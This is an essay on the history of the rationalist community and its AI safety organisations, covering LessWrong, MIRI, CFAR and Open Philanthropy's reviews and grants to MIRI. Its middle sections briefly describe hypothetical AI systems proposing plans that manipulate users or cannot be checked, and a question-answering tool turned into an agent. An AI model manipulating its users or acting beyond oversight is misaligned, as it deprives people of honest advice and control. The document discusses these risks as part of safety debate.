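# The Rationalist Community and Its AI Safety Organisations: Disputes over Truth-Seeking in the 2010s

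## The community, its organisations and what they promised

The rationalist community is a network of people who want to reason better than people do by default. It formed in the late 2000s around the website LessWrong and a few related blogs. Its members live in many countries, but its centre is the San Francisco Bay Area, where many work together and share houses. They distinguish epistemic rationality (forming beliefs that match the world) from instrumental rationality (acting to reach one's goals). The community's best-known writer is the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many members share his fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could wipe out humanity.

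Two nonprofits developed alongside the community. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies how to make advanced AI safe, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. During the 2010s, donors, former staff and members accused one or both of secrecy, insularity or loyalty to leaders. The critics mostly judged them by standards the founders had written down.

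### From the Singularity Institute to LessWrong

MIRI, the older of the two, began in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky founded with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to speed up the arrival of AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to believe that an AI smarter than people would be dangerous unless its builders gave it the right goals, and the Institute turned to that problem under the name "friendly AI". The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) summarises the argument. Once machines are better than people at designing AI, they can redesign themselves, and each version will be better at the job than the last. The result could be an "intelligence explosion", and whether it goes well depends on the goals the machines start with.

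Few people were interested. Yudkowsky ran a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to extend human abilities through technology, and according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* he often complained there that his correspondents could not think in ways he found obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. For example, if a claim has odds of 1 to 9, a 10% chance, then evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. The teaching failed, and he withdrew to work on AI directly but made less progress than he had hoped. He then set out to teach the reasoning skills that AI safety research required, until there was a culture that could keep producing researchers while he returned to his own work. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*,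 reprinted by the archive Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says that "after years of bogging down" he took up "the job of creating rationalists".

Yudkowsky had two reasons for thinking that AI safety needed better reasoners, the first of which concerned researchers. He wrote in *Go Forth and Create the Art!* that people who start thinking about thinking tend to go wrong at once, because they fall for fake explanations of the mind or for one amazing idea that supposedly solves everything. He had met those temptations in AI, and he offered his methods as a way to spot them. The Institute added that the most important problems have one exactly correct answer among many that look possible, which leaves little room for sloppy thought.

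Yudkowsky's other reason concerned supporters. In a passage reproduced in the anonymous essay *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), he argued that people give to a dogs' home as readily as to the prevention of human extinction, partly because of scope insensitivity, which means that their concern does not grow with the number of lives at stake. Someone who understood that error might see why an obscure institute in California deserved a donation.

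These reasons conflict, because a good researcher has to be able to find out that Yudkowsky is wrong, while a good supporter, on this argument, shows clear thinking partly by coming to agree with him. Yudkowsky saw some of this danger. He wrote that many of the rationalists he created would not care about his project, "and that's fine", and that anyone teaching rationality had to be able to stop talking about their own cause for a while. LessWrong opened with a ban on discussing the Institute and friendly AI. But by 2011 the Institute planned to cultivate LessWrong "as a resource for Singularity Institute" and to build a larger community of critical thinkers "for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising". It was open about this plan, but the plan meant that readers who came to LessWrong to learn about probability were also potential recruits or donors.

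The essays that drew such readers began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the systematic errors that psychologists call cognitive biases. The economist Robin Hanson started it in November 2006, and he and Yudkowsky became its main writers. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to start LessWrong, a community blog where anyone could register and members voted posts and comments up or down. Two years later the Institute counted over 100,000 unique visitors a month, and local groups were meeting in more than twenty cities. Yudkowsky's posts on the two sites between 2006 and 2009 became known as the Sequences. They cover probability, psychology, evolution, physics and AI, and by his own count there are more than six hundred. MIRI published about half of them as an e-book in 2015.

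Fiction brought in more people, including donors. From February 2010 to March 2015 Yudkowsky serialised *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter had found the site through the story. The *Timeline of the rationality community*, begun by Issa Rice, cites MIRI's survey of people who gave it more than $3,000 in 2013, four of whom had first come across MIRI through the novel.

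CFAR grew out of the Institute's teaching. In the summer of 2011 the Institute ran a week-long "minicamp" on rationality, then a boot camp that lasted until August. That year it planned to hand such work to a new organisation so that it could concentrate on research. Anna Salamon, who had worked at the Institute since 2008, had volunteered to address people's difficulty in thinking clearly about AI risk. She founded CFAR in 2012 with Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch. It was called the Feynman Foundation for its first year of formal existence, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, by Rice and Vipul Naik.

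The parent body then narrowed its own work. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* its director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced a coming change of name and the sale of its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. He also told supporters that a much larger share of their donations would go to research in 2013. The Institute became MIRI in January 2013. Its main programme in the following years was agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should decide, learn and trust itself.

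In February 2013 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's most popular writers, started a blog, Slate Star Codex, and much of the audience followed. Other regulars were also leaving, and LessWrong's own history gives several causes: the Bay Area community was growing, MIRI had enough support for Yudkowsky to return to research, CFAR was developing its techniques mostly offline, and well-known writers wanted blogs where they did not have to ask whether a subject was allowed. As a result, much of the community's thinking moved from a public, searchable forum into offices, workshops and living rooms, which is a large part of why later disputes about the years from 2013 to 2018 depend so heavily on memory.

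By 2016 some people were calling LessWrong dead. A team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt the site and opened the new version to the public in September 2017. The team was LessWrong's first full-time staff, and activity recovered, as Ruben Bloom recounts in *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019). In 2021 the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure and took on other projects for the community.

### The standards in the Sequences

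A group's epistemic culture is its habits for deciding what is true, including whom it trusts, what its members may say and how it handles error. Most groups never write theirs down, but Yudkowsky described the rationalists' at great length, and three of his themes recur in the later disputes.

One is that people should change their minds when the evidence changes. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* quotes Yudkowsky's list of skills that he thought many working scientists lacked, which includes the "difficult arts of actually updating on new evidence and relinquishing old beliefs". The list also includes self-honesty and thinking matters through for oneself instead of repeating what one has heard.

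Another principle is that an argument must be free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and various signs that give imperfect evidence of which one. An honest inquirer lists the signs, weighs them, and only then writes a probability on the bottom line. A salesman working for the owner of box A starts with the bottom line, "box A contains the diamond", and fills in the arguments above it. His arguments may be excellent, but they are no guide to where the diamond is, because he would have reached the same conclusion whatever the signs were. The principle applies to good causes too. Yudkowsky wanted campaigners of every kind to be able to face a discomforting truth that spoils "a fine righteous tirade".

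Critics have most pointedly quoted back the community's warnings about cults. *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, which Yudkowsky published on 12 December 2007, starts from a press report that Wikipedia's leading administrators had closed ranks against critics. He had not checked the report, and his point did not depend on it. He argued that a group with an unusual goal slides towards cultishness because its members are human, just as a house warms up once the air conditioning is off. He thought that neither a noble goal nor the word "rationality" protects a group, and compared using the word to hanging a sign that reads "Cold!" over the house. He also thought "Is it a cult?" was the wrong question, and proposed asking how much cultishness there is and where. In another essay he made fun of the member who reads that cults deprive people of sleep, notices that his own group does not, and feels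 reassured.

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned readers against relying on him alone. "You should not be getting all your rationality from one author", he wrote in *Go Forth and Create the Art!* in April 2009, as the Sequences neared their end. He knew of no true science that drew its strength from a single person. In the same essay he said the Sequences had covered too little about coordinating groups, teaching the skills and verifying that the teaching worked. The community therefore began with detailed advice on how one person should weigh evidence but very little on how an office, a board or a shared house should handle disagreement.

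In July 2010 a LessWrong user, Roko, posted an argument that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for years. He treated the argument as a potential information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread, and worried that it would distress readers. The ban made the idea famous. It also showed that the community, despite its taste for open argument, accepted a reason to restrict it, and that Yudkowsky could invoke that reason on his own.

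### What readers and donors could expect

The Sequences were advice about thinking, but many readers took them for much more. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed ten people close to the community's troubled offshoots for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, describes an implicit promise that there is an art of thinking better, that the community has worked it out, and that whoever learns it can solve their problems and join the small elite that shapes humanity's future. Brennan concludes that this is not true, and that most of what the community can teach is in an introductory statistics course and a good workbook on cognitive behavioural therapy.

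Yudkowsky came close to making that promise in a letter he wrote to members of the New York LessWrong group after visiting them around 2011. The goal, he said, was to "invent and test systematic methods for making people awesome". Taken literally, the word "test" committed rationalists to finding out whether their methods worked, and to admitting it if they did not.

The promises to donors were more concrete. The Singularity Institute described itself in 2011 as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It undertook to solve open problems in friendly AI theory, to publish more of its research, and to estimate how near AGI was (such estimates are now known as AI timelines). One of its four stated values was empiricism, which it explained as testing beliefs against reality. It also set itself a list of administrative reforms:

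- to publish its annual tax returns and independently audited accounts
- to have five independent board members
- to adopt public policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers and executive pay
- to have staff keep work logs that the board could read

The list implies that the charity, then eleven years old, did not yet do most of these things. The list is also candid, and it gave outsiders specific things to check.

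### Effective altruism and its funders

Some of the people who did the checking came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that overlaps with the rationalists and tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It got its name in 2011. In its plan of that year, the Institute still called it "optimal philanthropy" and listed it among the communities worth courting. LessWrong became one of the movement's main sources of members. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of EA there. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, investigates charities and recommends the few with the strongest evidence. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell's partnership with the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Most of the money it gives away is theirs, and it backs more speculative causes, including AI risk.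 It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

### Shared people, houses and money

The organisations were legally separate but socially close. Yudkowsky founded both MIRI and LessWrong, and Salamon went from MIRI to CFAR. CFAR also found researchers for MIRI. In July 2015 it ran the MIRI Summer Fellows programme, which Open Philanthropy understood to have been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". From February 2018 the two organisations held joint workshops on AI risk for computer scientists.

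Benton House, the first rationalist group house, was meant to recruit talented young people to the cause, according to Brennan. One of its residents, Mike Blume, later sat on CFAR's board with Salamon, as the EA Forum's entry on the Center for Applied Rationality records.

The same few funders paid for most of it. In the summer of 2016, Open Philanthropy awarded $1,035,000 to CFAR and $500,000 to MIRI within about a month. By June 2022, CFAR had received over $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, over $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn), and over $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. According to the EA Forum, LessWrong and Lightcone had by then received over $2.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $2 million from the Future Fund (the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX), and $760,000 from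 Open Philanthropy. Sometimes the person assessing a grant was effectively a colleague of the recipients. When the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the Effective Altruism Funds, gave CFAR $150,000 in April 2019, the grant's main investigator was Habryka, who was running LessWrong at the time and published his reasons for the grant.

Such overlap is common in small fields, and in 2012 there was hardly anyone else to hire or to ask for money. But it gives people more to lose in a quarrel. A researcher who fell out with MIRI might share a house with CFAR staff, hope for a grant from people who trusted both organisations, and have few friends outside the circle. The overlap also means that one organisation's endorsement of another is not independent evidence.

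How central Yudkowsky was to the community is debatable. Brennan says he has consistently avoided community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and shows little interest in running a cult. That may well describe daily life in the Bay Area accurately, but it fits less easily with the founding of LessWrong or the letter to New York. Newcomers were also expected to have read his essays, which could have given him great influence even if he never attended a house meeting.

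### Three charges

Critics of these organisations have often run together three charges that call for different evidence.

The charge of misrepresentation is that the organisations did not do what they told donors and recruits they would do. Plans, accounts and published research can largely settle it, but failure alone does not prove it, because a research institute can try hard, report honestly and still fail. *Why I'm Not A Postrat*, which is anonymous, argues that the community's two great hopes, making the public saner and teaching people to win at life, were never achievable, partly because holding true beliefs can put people at a disadvantage in a society that rewards fashionable ones. If that is right, the founders were mistaken, but it does not follow that they misled anyone. To show misrepresentation, a critic would need evidence that leaders knew their claims were false or kept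 describing work they had stopped doing as if it were continuing.

The charge of punishing dissent depends on whether people who disagreed lost jobs, invitations or standing because of it. Documents seldom show whether this happened. People leave small organisations for many reasons at once, and in a community where work, housing and friendship overlap, a critic can lose a great deal without anyone having ordered it. Harsh criticism on LessWrong is weak evidence either way, since a person may be free to post it and still be unwelcome at the office.

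The charge that membership harmed people usually concerns high-demand groups, a more neutral term than "cult" for groups that ask for most of a member's time, trust and social life. It also often concerns debugging, a practice in which one person guides another through a conversation meant to find and remove mental obstacles. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless, in a community Brennan otherwise finds "remarkably functional". Brennan is an insider whose interviewees included former partners, which made the interviews unusually candid but Brennan less detached. Whether the groups caused the harm is hard to establish because, in Brennan's account, the promise of the Sequences appeals most to people who already have serious problems. One would therefore expect more crises among members than among their neighbours even if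 the groups did nothing wrong. High demands do not prove harm either. Benton House asked its residents to work as though the future depended on them, but people from groups of that kind told Brennan about learning to drive, getting a first programming job and playing games that tested how well they could judge their own certainty.

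## How GiveWell and Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI

The longest outside assessment of MIRI began in 2011, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute and Holden Karnofsky was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. He continued it at Open Philanthropy, which by 2020 was funding more than half of MIRI's budget. Both sides published much of what they told each other, so accounts of this dispute rely far less on memory than accounts of many later ones.

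In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's fellowship programme, and some of Murray's colleagues. They told him that the Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. They had no immediate plans for more money, so Karnofsky asked whether existing donors should keep giving (a "hold") or stop (a "sell").

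Karnofsky accepted that an AGI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity and that one with the right goals would do enormous good. He doubted that the Institute's team could influence which came first. He wanted to see "impressive" achievements, meaning things many people had tried and few had managed, such as patents, publications or commercially viable products. The Institute had few of these, and its publications were in philosophy. He suggested that people with rare insight into AI ought to be able to make something harmless and useful along the way, such as a translation program.

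The staff answered that they had often changed course. Yudkowsky had dropped Flare, a programming language he was creating, after deciding that it addressed the wrong problem. The staff also feared that publishing generally useful knowledge about AGI might help someone build a dangerous one, an argument MIRI later used to justify keeping research secret. But they agreed that an outsider could reasonably hold back until there were results. Karnofsky's test could fail a team that is good at an odd theoretical problem but never produces a patent. However, outsiders who cannot judge the theory can still apply the test.

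Murray's group named Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, as one of its most impressive supporters. Tallinn had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for someone who could refute the Institute's ideas, and had found nobody. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) released their exchange, which consists of a phone call on 10 May and several weeks of emails. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call.

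Karnofsky said that working on safety tools so early was like trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet. Tallinn answered that he saw a double-digit percentage chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster. He compared his position to that of a patient with a terminal disease, for whom starting too early is much better than doing nothing. Later in the call, he added that such a patient does not insist that the search for a cure also yield commercial by-products. Amodei had a more basic doubt than Karnofsky. He thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would most likely not apply to whatever people ended up building, and that a company such as Google or Facebook might soon change everyone's idea of what an intelligent system is.

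### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky posted a long critique of the Institute on LessWrong. He wrote that GiveWell would not recommend it, and that he personally thought withholding money would probably serve the Institute's mission better than donating. He said he would be glad to lose the argument, or to see the Institute accept his objections and improve.

Karnofsky's most basic objection was to the Institute's plan to work out how to give an AGI a "Friendly" utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world by how good it is for people. The AGI would then act to bring about the highest-scoring state. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the Institute had built such an AGI and had a formal argument that it was safe, in which a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had found no fault. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if someone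 then switched it on. The formal definition of safety might be wrong, the programmers might have chosen values with consequences they had not foreseen, or the machine might have a faulty picture of the world. By the Institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these would be enough to cause catastrophe. He argued that complex plans usually fail without trial and error, and that this one left no room for it.

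Karnofsky thought there was a safer kind of AI that the Institute had neglected. He called it a tool, as opposed to an agent, and his example was Google Maps. In his emails to Tallinn he had sketched an AGI that would work in the same way:

1. Turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Use a fixed body of data to predict the outcome of each possible action.
3. Score the predicted outcomes and pick the best action.
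4. Show the user that action and its likely consequences.

An agent would go through the same first three steps and then carry out the action. Google Maps picks a route but does not drive the car. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings, ask again or ignore the advice, and the program has no goals that would give it a reason to deceive anyone. Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an "oracle", a machine with its own goals that people lock in a box and question. He believed that nearly all software could run as a tool, that AGI probably would too, and that a tool AGI could help people solve the safety problem before they built any agent. He argued that the Institute was encouraging the more dangerous design by assuming that AGI must be an agent.

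He also thought that the Institute's theory would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump. If ordinary programs kept improving instead, he expected people to have far better means of studying the problem by the time it became urgent. He put the probability that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant at over 90%. He did not calculate either of his 90% figures, and he admitted having no tight argument for the one about catastrophe.

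The rest of the critique dealt with the Institute as an organisation. Karnofsky complained of weak arguments and few strong endorsements. He doubted that even Thiel agreed with the Institute's specific views. Its staff spent most of their time on work other than AI research, such as LessWrong posts and rationality training, and had set hardly any goals that an outsider could measure. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the Institute, about 22% of that year's budget, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

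Karnofsky criticised the Institute's claim to unusual rationality, which was central to how the community saw itself. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he thought being able to write about rationality didn't show that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, just as writing good essays on basketball doesn't show that someone can play it well. He would have accepted major achievements, or wealth and power, as evidence. This was Yudkowsky's own standard, by which the rationalist is whoever is "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". Karnofsky thought that unearned confidence had already done damage, because when others rejected the Institute's arguments, its staff tended to blame the others' reasoning instead of re-examining their own.

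Some supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered, because "even an infinitesimal chance" of success would justify a donation when the whole future was at stake. He rejected this as a case of Pascal's Mugging, Yudkowsky's name for an argument in which the promised benefit is so large that a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives has the same expected value as saving a thousand people for certain. Anyone can win such an argument by naming a bigger number, so a donor can't use it to tell a good charity from a bad one. The Institute's leaders agreed with him. They said that the chance of AI having an enormous effect was not tiny, and that people should support the Institute only if they found it and its arguments strong.

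### The Institute's replies

Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and told him that each complaint was either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or wrong but not yet answered clearly in print. Karnofsky counted this in the Institute's favour. In later replies Muehlhauser conceded that the Institute's arguments were often vague, that it had hardly tried to get endorsements, and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. After his appointment he had telephoned the Institute's advisers, and most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Many of his reforms came straight from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. Three or four people now checked the bank accounts regularly. Yudkowsky added that he had never been able to run the organisation and had known it.

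Muehlhauser accepted only part of the criticism. He said the Institute had concentrated on building a movement because it had lacked the money and the people for a research team, and that withholding funding now would stop improvements already under way. He also denied that the case for its work depended on a sudden jump to AGI. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome.

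Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for a "rare gift" but defended the theory. He argued that the tool design leaves hard problems unsolved at every step, from understanding what the user wants to explaining the finished plan. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions. If a far more capable machine proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. They would have to trust the plan, which would be little safer than letting the machine act by itself. Programmers could try to score plans by how well users understood them or how happy users were with the results, but plans that manipulated users might then score well. He concluded that designing a safe tool would take the same specialists as designing a safe agent.

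He also thought it unfair to call the Institute negligent for not discussing tool AI, since leading AI researchers had proposed many other solutions but not that one. He added that plenty of software already acted without human approval, such as stability control in cars and automated trading programs. Karnofsky, unpersuaded, replied that programmers routinely build displays that let people understand software that works nothing like a human mind, and he asked for examples where this approach had failed.

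LessWrong's readers took the criticism well. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a discussion thread about the organisational complaints, one reader called them "Harsh but true" and another thought most of the complaints had been circulating on the site for some time. A third had often heard there that the Institute was a good place to donate, and found the critique persuasive. The community could therefore welcome a hard attack on its central charity, but Karnofsky was a courteous outsider with influence over donors, so his reception is weak evidence of what would have happened to an employee who had written the same thing.

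### Tools and agents today

AI companies have since built systems that test both sides' expectations. Large language models resemble the tool AI Karnofsky described in some ways. Nobody wrote a utility function for them by hand, and the first popular ones mostly produced text that a person could use or ignore.

It proved easy to turn a tool into an agent, as Tallinn had predicted. He warned Karnofsky in 2011 that anyone could do this with a question-answering machine by connecting it to a trivial "master" program, which would repeatedly query the machine for the next action and carry that action out. Karnofsky thought that connecting Google Maps to a car in this way was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Developers now do something very similar with language models. A simple program calls the model repeatedly, passes its answers to a web browser or a computer's command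 line, and feeds back the results. AI systems commonly work as agents because customers would often rather have a job done than get advice on how to do it.

Tallinn and Yudkowsky were therefore closer to the truth about the incentives. Karnofsky had considered that people might race to build agents, but he concluded that the remedy was security against reckless developers, who would ignore Friendliness theory anyway. The theory itself has held up less well, because companies made today's agents by training neural networks on huge amounts of data, without first designing a formal goal and proving that it would stay stable. This is closer to what Amodei expected in 2011. It does not settle whether such agents are safe, and Yudkowsky's worry about plans that people cannot check applies to them at least as much as to the machines he had in mind.

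### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

By October 2013 the Institute had become MIRI and turned to technical research. Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that month to discuss whether this was the right strategy. Karnofsky admits at the start of the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), that he and the other two often complained to each other about MIRI without really knowing what it was doing or why.

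Muehlhauser explained that nobody else was going to do this research, that it attracted stronger thinkers than strategy work did, and that academics took it more seriously. Steinhardt doubted both that mathematicians were the right people for the job and that builders had to design in safety from the start. Yudkowsky answered that testing could not give enough assurance. He argued that a system might pass ten thousand simulated trials and still fail in the real world, because real conditions differ from those in the trials and a machine that becomes far more intelligent changes its own circumstances more than any test can anticipate.

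Three years later Open Philanthropy tried to settle how valuable the research was by having experts read it. MIRI submitted five pieces of work from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. It deliberately favoured work by newer staff, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute. Each of the four written papers was read by two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah). Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, its officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth piece, a result on "logical induction" that MIRI had presented in person but not yet written up.

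The reviewers were only partly independent of MIRI. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI and Dewey had been a research associate of the Singularity Institute, while Amodei and Steinhardt had argued against MIRI's strategy in 2013. The field was so small that Open Philanthropy could hardly have found qualified reviewers with no connection to MIRI, and at least this group included critics as well as past associates.

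Four of the five pieces concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could in principle work out but has not. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer illustrates it with a distant digit of pi that nobody has computed. Mathematics already fixes the digit, so standard probability theory gives the claim that it is a 7 a probability of either 0 or 1. A sensible person who does not know the digit would say about 1 in 10, and would want the probabilities for the ten possible digits to add up to 1. MIRI's paper "Inductive Coherence" defines a way of assigning such probabilities and gives an algorithm that approaches them as it runs for longer.

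The reviewers were not very impressed. One said that the algorithm was useless in practice because its running time grows double-exponentially, and that a user who stopped it early would not know how close its current answer was to the final one. The same reviewer had glanced at a few other MIRI papers and thought their authors were "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but was enthusiastic about the general area. An adviser objected that the paper had little to do with safety. The adviser argued that a system can miss a mathematical pattern and still be safe if it knows how uncertain it is, while a system that would reason perfectly given unlimited time can be dangerous in the time it actually has.

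The remaining paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did better. It dealt with how software that rewrites itself could check that the new version is trustworthy. Gödel showed that a consistent, sufficiently powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so a program cannot simply use its own logic to certify a successor that relies on the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar got around this by assuming that a number of extremely large sets exist, each of which supports one more layer of checking. A program that starts with ten layers can approve a successor with nine, and so on down. They also built a prototype that proves the necessary theorems automatically. The outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, though those people could probably finish it in less than a year. But both advisers who read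 the paper doubted that real AI systems would face the problem, because such systems would probably not reason by proving theorems.

Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's work as a whole nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the Fallenstein and Kumar paper. The amount of work was about what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. All the leading AI systems are now based on deep learning, so that judgement looks more damaging to MIRI than it did in 2016.

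Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, accepted much of the criticism in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). One reviewer had found gaps in the proofs of a paper on prediction, and Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax" and said that a co-author had published clarifications. Another thought the same paper added very little to existing knowledge, and Soares agreed with nearly all of that review. He argued, however, that neither this paper nor "Inductive Coherence" mattered much alone. One gave a method for respecting logical relations between claims and the other a method for learning statistical patterns, and the simple versions of the two methods turned out to be incompatible. Trying to combine them had led MIRI to logical induction, which he considered much more interesting. He also regarded a very slow algorithm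 as progress, because MIRI was starting from ideal methods that no computer can carry out.

Soares traced the disagreement to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making a very intelligent machine safe without understanding the principles by which it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. A review of five papers could not test either belief.

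MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. The reviewers were indeed unimpressed. But if bad reviews were about equally likely either way, then by Bayes' theorem, one of the rationalists' own rules of reasoning, they should hardly change anyone's mind. MIRI could therefore stay confident despite the reviews, but it then needed to say what evidence would count against it. Soares answered that outsiders could judge MIRI's mathematical intuitions more easily over time, as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to. This was reasonable, but it was little help to a funder who had to decide in 2016.

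### Why the grants grew

Open Philanthropy had considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Because of its "strong reservations", it gave $500,000 instead, roughly a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It gave several reasons for making a grant at all. It was unsure of its own judgement, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others took it seriously, and the advisers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. MIRI's new programme on machine learning might be better than its old research. Its senior staff had also put far more time into the review than charities usually do.

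Open Philanthropy had other worries besides the research. It thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the safety problem, and that some unprofessional behaviour by staff had carried similar risks. MIRI also had little contact with academia and almost no practical experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year and to reassess it more thoroughly after two. To keep funding MIRI after that, it would probably need a stronger case that the research was relevant, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit.

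In October 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support early, awarding MIRI $3.75 million over three years and aiming to cover about half its budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It remained sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but now thought that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in the field by then, and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

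Open Philanthropy published less of its reasoning for later grants. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) announces a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy said it saw the pros and cons much as before. It gave the same explanation in 2020, when it awarded $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) called this its largest grant to date. About $1.46 million of it came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. The 2020 grant and the money still due from the 2019 award together gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its expected budget. The four general grants from 2016 to 2020 totalled about $14.6 million.

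### Reform or generosity

One reading of these events is that MIRI followed the advice in its founders' essays by inviting hard criticism, conceding what it could not defend, and changing. The best evidence for this is how the complaints changed between 2012 and 2016. In 2012 Karnofsky objected that the staff spent little time on research and that the Institute had failed to look after its money. By 2016 MIRI was plainly doing research, and Open Philanthropy's main objection was to the research itself. MIRI also reviewed Open Philanthropy's unflattering account before publication and published detailed answers in which it admitted weaknesses.

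The other reading is that MIRI's funding grew faster than the evidence for its work. Annual support rose almost ninefold between the 2016 grant and 2020. In that time Open Philanthropy reported one important new piece of technical evidence, the review of logical induction. It said that it would not normally make a comparable grant on that kind of evidence alone. It published no new technical assessment with the 2019 or 2020 grants, although by its own timetable a deeper one was due around 2018.

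Open Philanthropy could reply that a funder can back a project without believing in it. If AI risk is important and few people work on it, funding an unusual approach that will probably fail can be a good bet, especially as the funder's total spending rises. This differs from the Pascal's Mugging that Karnofsky rejected, since a "nontrivial" chance is not an infinitesimal one. But Open Philanthropy never published a number for that chance, so outsiders can't tell how much the two arguments differ. Grant size also affects how others see the recipient. In 2016 Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 partly because it would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", and outsiders could easily have taken the much larger sums that followed as a sign of much greater confidence.

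MIRI became better run and did the kind of work it described to donors, but the published evidence for the value of that work improved much less than its income. This was not misrepresentation by MIRI, because its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, knew the weaknesses and had published them. Whether Open Philanthropy was candid about its own decisions is a separate dispute. Its 2016 review was possible only because MIRI could give outsiders papers to read, and from late 2018 MIRI kept most of its new research private.

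## MIRI's secret research and the argument from dangerous information

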